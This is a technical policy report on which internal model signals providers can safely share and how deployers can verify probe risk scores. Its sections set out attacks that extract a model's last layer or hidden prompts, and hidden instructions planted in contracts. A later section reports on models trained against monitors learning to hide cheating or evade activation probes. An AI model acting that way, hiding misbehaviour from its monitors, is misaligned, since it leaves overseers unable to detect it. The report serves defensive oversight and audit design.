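Two teams independently showed that this applied to commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only the top few tokens, but it also offered *logit bias*, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of tokens the user chooses. Together, the two features revealed enough information to reconstruct the full logits.

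| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the gpt-3.5 models. To protect the weights of the three models marked in the table, the researchers estimated the cost of recovering the last layer but did not recover it.

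Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that studying gpt-3.5-turbo cost under $1,000. Their measurements suggested a width of 4,600 to 4,650, but they settled on 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the measurement. They then guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token. That guess is less certain because it depends on the model having a typical ratio of width to size.

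Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable to the same attack, and Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the expense to deter attackers, because a patient user could in principle still infer logits from logit bias alone.

The attack didn't recover any layers below the last one. Those layers don't reduce to one matrix multiplication, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to them. The last layer also holds only a small share of a large model's weights. In Llama 65B, with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues found no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered, and Finlayson and colleagues point out that knowing the width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model.

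Finlayson and colleagues call the leak a feature because customers could use it to detect unannounced updates. The space of possible logits works as a signature for a model. It changes when the provider retrains the whole model, but not when the provider changes only a hidden prompt.

### Recovering a prompt from activations

Activations are the most dangerous signal for leaking prompts, which harms the people who wrote them. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that in a standard language model with randomly initialised weights, two different prompts produce different final activations with probability one, and that ordinary training doesn't change this. They also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several open models and found no two identical.

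The same researchers wrote a program that recovers a prompt from the activations of all its tokens at one layer. An activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so someone who has the weights can confirm the text one token at a time. The program recovered all 100 twenty-token test prompts to GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered every ten-token test prompt to versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights compressed to four bits. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search on GPT-2's last layer to recover up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. They concluded that these activations are as sensitive as the text.

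The program needs the model's weights, which an auditor using a provider's endpoint doesn't have. It also needs an activation for every token, because Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient method that works from the final token's activation alone. The theorem treats activations as exact numbers, but models store them with limited precision. An activation with a width of 8,192 and 16 bits per number holds 131,072 bits, which is too few to distinguish all possible sequences of more than about 7,400 tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000.

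However, an attacker may be able to reconstruct prompts from activations without having the weights. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who has permission to read activations, secretly stores them and reconstructs the text later. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered. With the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they recovered a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer with an F1 of 86.88 out of 100. Without any weights, they trained a second model to translate activations back into text, and it scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Training such a model requires activations for text the attacker already knows, which an endpoint that returned raw activations would supply.

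This matters little when the recipient already has the text. In the earlier example, the bank's auditor submitted the 400 conversations, so the auditor would learn nothing new about customers from the activations, but might learn something about instructions or reasoning that the provider keeps hidden. The danger is greater if activations go to someone who has no right to read the conversation, such as an outside firm that stores monitoring data. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that systems which store or transmit activations should meet the same data-protection obligations as systems that handle prompts. That seems right on this evidence, so if the bank has to delete a customer's messages, it should also delete any stored activations.

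### Recovering a prompt from probabilities

Token probabilities can also reveal a hidden prompt, such as the standing instructions the bank adds to every question. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reconstruct prompts from the probabilities at up to 64 steps of a reply. This model exactly recovered 60.5% of a set of coding prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, while the best method that read only the reply recovered 16.9%. Llama 3 Instruct was harder to attack, perhaps because its post-training was more thorough. The same approach recovered 21.6% of its coding prompts and 5.1% of a set of prompts written for a general assistant.

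The method needs probabilities for at least as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions, or several thousand at each step. A list of the top five provides too few unless the user can also apply logit bias.

The 16.9% shows that ordinary text also leaks prompts. *PTP* (2026) describes another method of this kind, which trains a model to take a reply and generate a prompt that could have produced it. The bank should therefore keep real secrets out of its standing instructions whether or not the provider returns probabilities. It should also keep the probabilities on its own servers, since customers who see only the chat window have no use for them.

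### Training a rival model

*Distillation* means training one model to imitate another's outputs. Detailed probabilities make each output more informative for this training. In the loan example, the text shows only that the reply began with "Yes", while the probabilities also show how likely "No" was. With text alone, it would take about 890 replies to the same question to estimate the probability of "Yes" to within three percentage points.

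But withholding probabilities doesn't prevent distillation. PromptRiskDB, an online database of AI threats, summarises a report by Anthropic on campaigns that used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train other labs' models on Claude's outputs. Claude models have never returned token probabilities, as Hsiao found, so these campaigns must have relied on the text the models wrote. The figures don't show how well the resulting models imitated Claude, or how many queries access to probabilities would have saved.

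It is therefore reasonable for the provider to worry commercially about sharing full probabilities at every token, but much less so about sharing them only for the few tokens that decide whether a loan carries a fee. Risk scores would do little to help someone imitate the model, because they don't show how to write a good reply. But live scores should stay hidden from the person typing, as in Aldridge and Krawciw's fraud system, because that person could use them to learn what triggers an alarm.

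### How much data each signal carries

A simple way to compare the signals is by size. The figures below are based on four bytes to identify a token, four for its probability, and two for each number in an activation or a set of logits.

| Signal | Size per token | Size for a 300-token reply |
|---|---|---|
| One 8-bit risk score | 1 byte | 300 bytes |
| Five token probabilities | About 40 bytes | 12 kilobytes |
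| One activation of width 8,192 | 16 kilobytes | 4.9 megabytes |
| Full logits over 200,000 tokens | 400 kilobytes | 120 megabytes |

The signals vary enormously in size, which supports a rough rule that a provider can share scores freely but should be careful with anything in the last two rows. Size is otherwise a poor guide to harm. Full logits take up about 24 times as much space as an activation, but they can't contain more information about the prompt than the final activation does, because the model computes them from it. Nazir and colleagues used this to compress the full probabilities, without loss, to about as many numbers as the model's width. The logits do add information about W, but it only becomes visible over many replies.

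A large volume of data doesn't necessarily reveal the model either. Full logits for 350,000 tokens would take up 140 gigabytes, as much as the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes each, but they would reveal only the last layer, up to a linear transformation.

Small signals can leak a lot if the recipient controls the query. In 2024, users could expose a model's last layer from a list of its top five tokens because they could choose which tokens appeared there. A small signal can also be sensitive in itself. One byte that rates a named customer's risk of self-harm is private medical information, and a description of an activation, perhaps two kilobytes long, may directly reveal what the customer asked.

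### Safeguards and what they cost

**Rounding** barely reduces a risk score's usefulness, because the gateway only compares the score with a threshold. But the provider has to choose the right scale. If the bank needs a very low false positive rate, its threshold may be close to 1, where scores of 0.9971 and 0.9989 would both round to 1.00. Rounding the probe's logit instead gives 5.8 and 6.8, which the bank can still tell apart.

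Rounding and noise work less well for richer signals. Carlini and colleagues expect that enough noise in the logits would prevent their attack, but warn that it could make the model less useful. A recipient may also be able to average the noise away. If the provider adds fresh noise to each answer, averaging 100 answers to the same request cuts the error to about a tenth.

To protect activations, Dong and colleagues tried quantization (storing numbers less precisely), randomly dropping values, adding noise to the input, and a form of *differential privacy*, which adds noise in amounts chosen to mask any one input. Each defense either failed to stop their attack that needs no access to the weights or badly damaged the model's performance. They were partly concerned with systems that pass activations between machines to produce a reply. If a provider instead gave an auditor a noisy copy of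 the activations, the noise could affect only the auditor's measurements and not the reply. An endpoint that sends out only the results of the measurements, not the activations, avoids this trade-off.

A **top-k limit**, which returns probabilities for only the k most likely tokens, protects the last layer only if users can't choose which tokens appear. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest forbidding requests that combine logit bias with log probabilities, which would make their attack about ten times as expensive. Removing logit bias altogether would be safer. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method for recovering full outputs without it, although Carlini and colleagues warned that temperature and similar settings might also make this possible. Some deployers use logit bias to block unwanted tokens, but many of them could use a simple list of forbidden tokens instead. The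 bank would lose little under any of these rules, since the top five probabilities were enough to compute useful entropy measures in Mason and Anand's tests.

The provider can also add false dimensions to the last layer. Carlini and colleagues show that this can make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768 without noticeably changing its predictions. A design in which logits don't lie in a low-dimensional space would prevent the leak completely, but the provider would have to train a new model.

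**Delaying the signal** helps against people who use it as live feedback, but it doesn't reduce what a recipient eventually learns. A one-day delay would be acceptable for a compliance log and most audits, but not for a gateway that has to stop a transfer.

**Query quotas** limit how much a recipient can accumulate. Three logit vectors are too few to reveal the tiny model's width of 4, and a few hundred are too few to reveal a commercial model's width of several thousand. Quotas are hard to enforce, because a customer can open more accounts, as with the 24,000 in Anthropic's report, and several recipients can pool what they collect. Carlini and colleagues add that a quota based on a model's width would itself reveal that width. Quotas work better for a small number of identified organisations, but they cut off some legitimate audits before completion.

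**Aggregation** suits audit queries because auditors often want to compare groups. The counts in the earlier example, 118 test conversations and 14 real ones, reveal very little about any one customer. But an auditor could repeat the query with one conversation removed and see whether the count fell. A minimum group size doesn't prevent this, but adding random noise of a few conversations to each count would hide the change and leave the gap between 118 and 14 obvious. Aggregation also prevents the auditor from finding the individual conversations that need attention, so the provider would have to allow a few detailed follow-up queries.

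**Isolated environments**, such as a locked-down server or a room at the provider's offices, let an auditor run richer experiments while the raw data stays inside and only approved results leave. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluations but consider them unfeasible for now. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer's hardware, still require everyone to be online at the same time. Software that lets auditors compute on data they can't see must become more efficient before it can reliably handle large models.

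These environments also let the provider watch the auditor. If the provider sees the test questions, they may end up in training data and spoil later tests. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on their semi-private questions and held back the fully private set. Bucknall and colleagues also find that current methods for outside evaluation rarely protect the evaluator. The bank's auditor should therefore keep some conversations for tests that the provider can't record.

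**Vetting recipients** makes stronger signals easier to justify. Charnock and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements, limiting each person's access to the information they need, and accounts that expire automatically. They also note that an evaluator who works for several AI companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, a risk that contracts don't easily remove. They conclude that providers can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use. They base this judgement on those industries rather than on tests of the safeguards with AI models, but it fits the modest results of the 2024 attacks.

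### A proposed budget for sensitive outputs

Quotas are harder to enforce when the same data can leave by several routes. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a way to enforce them. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

Das defines *sensitive model information* as anything about a model that needs stricter rules than its ordinary output. Examples include weights, logits, log probabilities, activations, diagnostic data and reasoning traces. In this design, permission to compute a result does not include permission to release it. The provider's system holds each result until a final check confirms the model, the recipient, the type and amount of data, and how much the recipient has already received.

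In the draft's main example, an evaluation partner may receive 100 detailed log-probability responses. The system counts each response before releasing it and releases none after the 100th, though the model may still compute more. Restoring an old copy of the software doesn't reset the count, and if two requests arrive at once when only one response is left, only one succeeds. The same check has to cover debugging tools, shared memory and any other route by which the data could leave. If the system crashes after counting a response but before delivering it, the partner may lose that response, which Das considers better than releasing it twice.

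The design doesn't prevent distillation from ordinary replies, and Das doesn't claim it does. The accompanying software is a Python demonstration that passed 14 tests. It has not run on a graphics processor, and it lacks protection against restored copies and alternative routes, as noted in its status report.

The draft also has no official standing. Das is an independent inventor, the IETF has not adopted it, and version 03, from September 2026, expires on 10 March 2027. Das's patent disclosure, *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction* (2026), lists a related patent application whose claims no office has yet granted. If an adopted IETF standard depends on those claims, Das would license them on reasonable terms, possibly for a fee.

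The draft doesn't specify how large a budget should be or what counts as one release, and whether a budget for logits protects anything depends on both. Such a budget has to count tokens rather than responses. If each of the partner's 100 responses contained full logits for 300 tokens, the partner would receive 30,000 logit vectors, about seven times as many as it takes to expose the last layer of a model with a width of 4,096.

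## Checking that reported signals are genuine and stay informative

A release budget limits how much data leaves the provider's machines, but doesn't show that the data is true. Suppose the bank's assistant proposes a transfer and the provider attaches a risk score of 0.12. The provider wrote both the score and the version fields next to it, so the bank can't tell from them whether a probe ran. A score can also be wrong by accident. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) mention a bug in Anthropic's serving software that kept it from picking the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

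The bank needs answers to four questions:

- Did the stated model process the request?
- Did the stated probe run on that model's activations?
- Did the provider report every result it owed?
- Does the probe measure what its label says?

No single method answers them all.

| Method | Stated model ran | Stated probe ran | All results reported | Probe fits its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed logs | Records the claim only | Records the claim only | Yes, for requests the deployer counts itself | No |
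| Secret test prompts | Can reveal a change | No | Only for the test prompts | Yes, for cases like the tests |
| Replay by an inspector | Yes, for sampled requests | Yes, for sampled requests | Only if the deployer picks the sample | No |
| Trusted hardware | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes, if the attested program includes the probe | Yes, if the program releases no reply without a score | No |
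| Zero-knowledge proofs | Yes, for the version proved | Yes, if the proof covers the probe | Only if every reply needs a proof | No |

### Signed logs

The provider can write a log entry for every request, containing the score and a *hash* of the model, the probe and the request. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the original changes. Each entry's hash also covers the one before it:

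h_t = Hash(entry_t ‖ h_{t−1}),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, uses a chain like this for models that keep learning after release. If the provider edits a score from March after a fraud comes to light, every later hash changes and no longer matches the copy the bank saved in April.

But the chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. The bank can't check the hash of the weights because it doesn't have them, and Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the party under suspicion signs the receipt. Nagaraj points out that if a firm has to stop using a model whenever it reports a material change, it has a motive to change the model without reporting it.

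Logs are better at revealing omissions. The bank's gateway can number its own requests and look for any without a score. The gateway can't detect a probe that the provider ran but never mentioned, so the contract should list the probes in advance. A signature also commits the provider to a specific claim, which an inspector can later disprove if it is false.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing deployed models by how close they are to use and which adversaries they would stop. Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning or tool calls. These signatures let each company recognise its own earlier output, but don't give outsiders independent proof of where that output came from.

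### Secret test prompts

The bank can test the score without the provider's help. It might write 100 contracts, plant a hidden instruction in half of them and send them all from ordinary accounts over several weeks. If 45 of the 50 contracts with planted instructions score above the threshold, and only two of the other 50 do, the bank has good evidence that the score tracks hidden instructions in contracts like these. Providers can publish their own test results, but Ansari found no provider that signs them cryptographically, so readers have to trust the reporting.

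Good results don't show how the provider produced the score. A text filter might do as well as a probe on these contracts, but it would add less to the bank's own text checks.

The provider might also treat tests differently from real use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes "fairwashing", in which a provider gives customers a biased model but switches to an unbiased one during an audit. Bucknall and colleagues see a commercial reason for such swaps, since the version customers like best may not do best in an audit. Test prompts should therefore look like normal traffic, and the bank should retire them after a few uses because the provider has seen them.

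Nobody knows the right answer for some properties, such as whether a model is aware that it is being evaluated but doesn't say so. For these, an auditor can only test the probe on a model that researchers have trained to have the property, and hope that the result carries over to the model being audited.

### Replay of sampled requests

An inspector with access to the model can rerun a logged request and compare the results. They rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition varies with the hardware and the load. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always used the most likely token.

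Their method allows for this noise by having both sides use the same random seed. The seed fixes a number g_i for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the token with the highest value of

ℓ_i + T g_i,

where ℓ_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature. The inspector runs the recorded reply through the model in one pass and measures how far each recorded token falls below the highest value. If the highest is 7.31 and the recorded token has 7.29, rounding could explain the gap. Frequent gaps of 2 or 3 would suggest a different model or different settings. In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could tell a model from a copy compressed to four bits almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens.

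A probe involves no random choice, so the inspector only has to compare two scores and allow for rounding. But a matching score doesn't prove that the stated model wrote the reply. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about activation fingerprints, which are compressed activations that a provider sends with its text. A provider could get the text from anywhere, run the stated model over it and send genuine fingerprints. Similarly, a provider could let a cheaper model choose the payee and then compute a genuine probe score on the stated model. The inspector therefore has to check the tokens as well as the score.

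The number of replays needed depends on how often the provider falsifies scores. If it falsifies a share f of them, n random replays have a (1 − f)^n chance of missing every false one. A 95% chance of catching a provider that falsifies 1% of its scores requires 299 replays. If it falsifies only the most awkward score in every 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 replays. The bank should therefore choose many of the replayed requests itself, favouring large transfers and customer complaints, and name them only after the provider has signed the log.

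Replay also requires the weights, the hidden instructions and the seed. Song notes that customers of closed models never have these. An inspector would have to work inside the provider's systems and confirm that the weights loaded there match the hash in the log.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof. The provider commits to all the model's activations, then reveals only those needed to recompute a few neurons along random paths from the output back to the input. The researchers tested it on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B. The check is designed to catch a substantially different model, so a slightly altered one might pass. It also reveals some of the model's internal values.

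### Trusted hardware

*Attestation* is cryptographic or hardware evidence that a stated program and model produced an output. The hardware version relies on a secure enclave, or *trusted execution environment*, which even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware hashes a program as it loads. After producing a reply, the program hashes the request and reply, and the hardware signs this hash along with the program's own. A customer checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of the approved version. If the program contained the model, the probe and a rule that no reply may be sent without its probe score, the bank could use the signature to answer the first three of its questions.

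*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller system that attests that an agent's safety filter ran. The system detected all 210 simulated attempts to alter the filter, the signature or the reply. Running inside the enclave made responses and filtering 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took about a tenth of a second to produce. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one.

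These figures don't measure the overhead of attesting a large model, because the agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the enclave and was called over the internet. Ansari notes that Nvidia documents this kind of protection for its H100 and B200 processors. But none of the four vendors in the taxonomy (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered attested inference through its model interface, so there is no overhead figure for a commercial flagship model, with or without a probe. Ansari expects such attestation to take two to three years, and a certificate tying each output to its input, weights and hardware to take five to ten.

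Attestation also moves trust to other parties. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that attestation depends on components the customer has to assume are trustworthy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that its strength depends on the hardware vendor and on an up-to-date record of what the approved system should look like. According to *Crossroads* (2026), researchers have found hardware flaws that let attackers forge attestations. A provider with physical control of the machines may be well placed to exploit such flaws. Ansari rates attestation as only partial protection against a deployer with a state's resources, and finds no mechanism that gives full protection.

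Even a sound attestation shows only that the filter ran. One of the filters Jin and colleagues tested caught just 54% of unsafe content. They warn against advertising such an attestation as proof of safety, because a dishonest developer can also design an agent to get past a public filter.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It then sends a proof that those weights turn a given prompt into a given reply, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of that claim.

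As recently as November 2025, these proofs took far too much computation for large models. That month, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* presented a system for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but timed only separate components. One matrix multiplication took about 57 hours. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduced the computation by proving only a sample of layers, and reports a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters.

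By November 2026, complete proofs took much less computation than before. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every layer of a 32-billion-parameter model and also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. Song's FlashProve-Next is a separate project that checks a random sample of the computation.

| System | Model | Proving cost | Weights stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one graphics processor, or 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | No |
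| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second on one processor, or 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the text | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds for one proof | Intended, but the privacy argument is incomplete |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts the published slowdowns from these proofs at roughly 10 to 1,000 times. In September, Ansari judged the overhead orders of magnitude too high for commercial use and estimated that the proofs were five to ten years away. That still seems right for proving every reply, but too pessimistic for audits that prove only a sample. If a proof costs 50 to 90 times as much as the reply, proving one reply in 10,000 would add about 0.5% to 0.9% to the provider's computing bill.

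The systems still have serious gaps. Sable's proofs gradually reveal the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only whether one token is the most likely continuation of the text before it, and the system doesn't check random sampling. Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the usual version at 86.3% of positions, so if a provider served the usual version, its proof would cover a different computation from the one behind the bank's results. Song's system works with the model as served, but its default settings allow almost half of the computation or the tokens in a response to be wrong.

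None of these demonstrations includes an activation probe. Song's proof leaves out token probabilities and outside classifiers, though a provider could cover a classifier by committing to it as a separate model. A linear probe would probably add little computation to a proof, since it needs only a few thousand multiplications per token. *NanoZK* (2026) commits to the activations after each layer, which would be a natural place to attach a probe, but the paper gives proof sizes only for small models. Anthropic's demonstration used an open model from Meta, not Claude, so the amount of computation needed to produce proofs for a current flagship model is also unknown.

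### Who can verify an aggregate score

Mason and Anand hold the provider responsible for a model's honesty when outsiders see only text, and they extend this argument to aggregate scores. These scores can point to risky outputs, but without full telemetry, outsiders can't verify them independently, so responsibility stays "partially concentrated" in the provider. If the bank gets only a score, the provider keeps most of the responsibility, because it chooses the probe, runs it and is the only party able to notice a mistake.

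The bank can use secret test prompts to measure how often a score misses planted attacks, without seeing any raw telemetry. Replay, attestation and proofs also let outsiders verify an aggregate score while the activations stay inside the provider's systems. Full telemetry wouldn't be enough by itself, since a provider could export genuine activations from a model that didn't write the reply. However much data outsiders get, they need a way to trace it to the computation that produced the reply.

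Mason and Anand anticipate part of this objection. They say that hash chains and trusted hardware reinforce their argument, because these tools work only if the owner chooses to record and export the evidence. That is true of every method here except test prompts. But a regulator or a large customer can remove that choice by making replay or attestation a condition of doing business. The provider would then have to produce the evidence, and the inspector would have to check it. The bank would still have to test whether the score works on its own documents.

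### When a low score becomes the goal

A score can pass all the checks on its computation and still stop being useful. If banks buy the model with the lowest average risk score, or a regulator penalises high ones, the provider gains by training models that score low. In the most direct case, training would maximise

R = r − λp,

where r is the reward for doing the task, p is the probe's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can increase R by behaving better, but also by changing its activations so that the probe misses the bad behaviour.

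For example, the small probe from earlier gave the activation (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 0.73. Its coefficient for the third number was −2, so if training raises that number from 0.5 to 2, the score falls to 0.12. The assistant may still obey the hidden instruction if its later layers adapt to the change. A real model has many more ways to change like this. In an activation with 5,120 numbers, a linear probe responds to only one direction, and changes in the 5,119 directions perpendicular to it don't affect its score.

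A score can become less informative even if the provider never includes it in the reward. If the provider trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest average score, it may have picked the version on which the probe is least accurate.

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 showed that training against monitors can have this effect, but doesn't always. When researchers penalised reasoning models for writing about cheating, some models kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Other models learned to evade activation probes, especially simple ones that score each token separately rather than combining information across tokens. Evasion tended to carry over to other probes of the same kind. In some settings the penalty made models behave more honestly, particularly when training also kept the model close to the original. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no penalty on the probe's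 score, could also weaken a probe by shifting the model's internal representations.

Token probabilities may be vulnerable too. Mason and Anand leave open whether a provider could train a model to be confident in its fabrications.

### Held-out probes and confirmed incidents

A provider can use one probe during development and keep another solely for reporting. The two should read different layers and differ in design and training examples, so that changes to the model that hide a behaviour from one are less likely to hide it from the other. Suppose both probes used to flag 90% of the planted instructions that the assistant obeyed. If the development probe now flags 40% and the reporting probe still flags 90%, the model has probably changed in a way that hides the behaviour from the development probe.

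The bank can't easily confirm that the provider kept the second probe out of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs about training for models with up to 13 billion parameters. At that size, proving the operations it covers took about 131 seconds for a 512-token test. Such a proof would have to cover every training step to rule out use of the probe, and it still wouldn't show whether someone had used the score to choose between finished models.

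An auditor can avoid this problem by having a probe created after the model's training has ended. The provider freezes the model and signs its hash. The auditor then supplies new labelled examples, and the provider trains a probe on them. The model can't have been trained against this probe, though it may still evade it if the probe resembles an older one. Since the provider has now seen the examples, the auditor needs new ones for the next version of the model. Bucknall and colleagues recognise that evaluators may need to keep their methods and metrics secret as well as their data, because developers might otherwise build models just to meet the metrics. An attested enclave could keep an audit probe secret for longer, provided the hardware also hides it from the provider.

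If the probe's average score halves after an update, the assistant may be following fewer hidden instructions, or the probe may be missing more of them. To help tell which, the bank can check how the probe scored confirmed incidents that the bank discovered in other ways, such as through complaints or payment checks. Suppose the probe gave high scores to 45 of 50 such incidents before the update and to 30 of 50 afterwards. A fall from 90% to 60% is unlikely to be due to chance, so the probe has probably become less informative. The bank has to exclude incidents it found only because the probe flagged them, since they would make the probe's recall look too high. One bank might need years to collect 50 incidents, so several would have to pool theirs.

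The provider can also look for drift between audits. Nagaraj proposes a fixed set of inputs that both the firm and its validator hold. After each update, the firm compares the old and new output probabilities using

D = Σ p_old ln(p_old / p_new),

summed over the possible outputs for every input. The total is zero if nothing has changed, and the bank could require a new test of the probe when it passes an agreed limit. But Nagaraj also proves that at any finite level of precision, some changes to the weights are too small for telemetry to detect. The theorem doesn't say how large those changes can be or whether they matter, but Nagaraj concludes that telemetry can't replace periodic inspections.

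## Deciding who receives which signals

The bank's gateway needs only a score, within about a second. Inspectors who rerun requests and test probes need much deeper access, but they can usually wait weeks for it. Before sending a signal, a provider should consider what decision the recipient would use it for and what a dishonest recipient could do with it.

### Four kinds of recipient

Anyone with a payment card can usually open an account with a provider, so its customers include people who are trying to get round its safeguards. Any signal the provider sends to every customer has to be safe for those people to see. Codes that explain why a reply stopped are safe, and so are probabilities for the top few tokens if users can't choose which tokens appear. Live risk scores based on the model's activations are unsafe to share this widely because attackers could use them to learn how to avoid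 an alarm.

Banks, hospitals and other regulated deployers are easier to trust with such scores. The provider knows who they are, they answer to a regulator, and they can hold a transfer or call in an employee when a score is high. An attacker who hides an instruction in a contract won't see the score as long as the bank keeps it on its own servers. But regulation is only a rough guide to who qualifies. A small software company whose agents pay invoices has the same need as the bank, and the provider could verify its identity and offer it the same terms.

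Auditors need to ask questions that nobody anticipated, so they are the natural users of an audit endpoint. They can sign confidentiality agreements and need access to only a limited set of conversations for a limited time.

Public authorities have to check the provider even when it doesn't want to cooperate, so they need unredacted audit findings, incident records and the right to run their own tests. A continuous feed of risk scores from all users' conversations would help them much less, and it would give the state a list of people whose messages a probe had flagged, mostly by mistake.

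| Recipient | Signals | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Every customer | Probabilities of the top few tokens, reasons for stopped replies, and whether the provider's checks ran | Users can't choose which tokens appear |
| Regulated deployers | The same, plus activation-based risk scores for their own traffic | Verified identity, and scores hidden from end users |
| Contracted auditors | Audit endpoint | Confidentiality, an agreed period and a log of queries |
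| Public authorities | Unredacted findings, incident records and their own tests | A legal basis, and no standing feed of users' scores |

### Access levels for outside evaluators

In their January 2026 taxonomy, Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for outsiders who test a model for dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | When it might suit |
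|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, written reasoning, versions from during training, a version without safety training, and safety filters that the evaluator can switch off | System prompt, topics covered in training and a list of safeguards; at least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Log probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, and the responses of safety classifiers | Tool configurations and detailed evaluation methods | A significant jump in capabilities |
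| AL3 | Activations, gradients, full logits, fine-tuning towards any objective, and the classifiers themselves | Detailed contents of the training data and full internal reports; more than 20 business days | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

At AL1, an evaluator learns how often a model does something mainly by prompting it repeatedly. If the model gives a harmful one-word answer with a probability of 0.001, the evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At AL2, the evaluator could read that probability from a single run if the interface reports it for that word. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. At AL3, the evaluator can look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming and change its activations to see the effect.

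Token probabilities and classifier scores both belong to AL2, which Charnock and colleagues consider "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They were considering access for vetted evaluators, so their view doesn't support sending the same signals to every customer. An audit endpoint that returns feature readings without raw activations offers more than AL2 but much less than AL3. The taxonomy counts limited views of activations as grey-box access, but lists activations only at AL3, where the evaluator has full access to them.

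In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The evidence that such access uncovers more problems came from open models. They also point out that deeper access loses much of its value if evaluators have no time to use it. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which would barely be enough to choose a feature, test it on held-out conversations and run the causal checks.

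### What the law requires

The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York deal with documents, evaluations and incident reports. None of them requires a provider to send live internal signals to deployers.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested don't show whether the provider complies, or if it is investigating systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover an audit endpoint, though it doesn't mention activations. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

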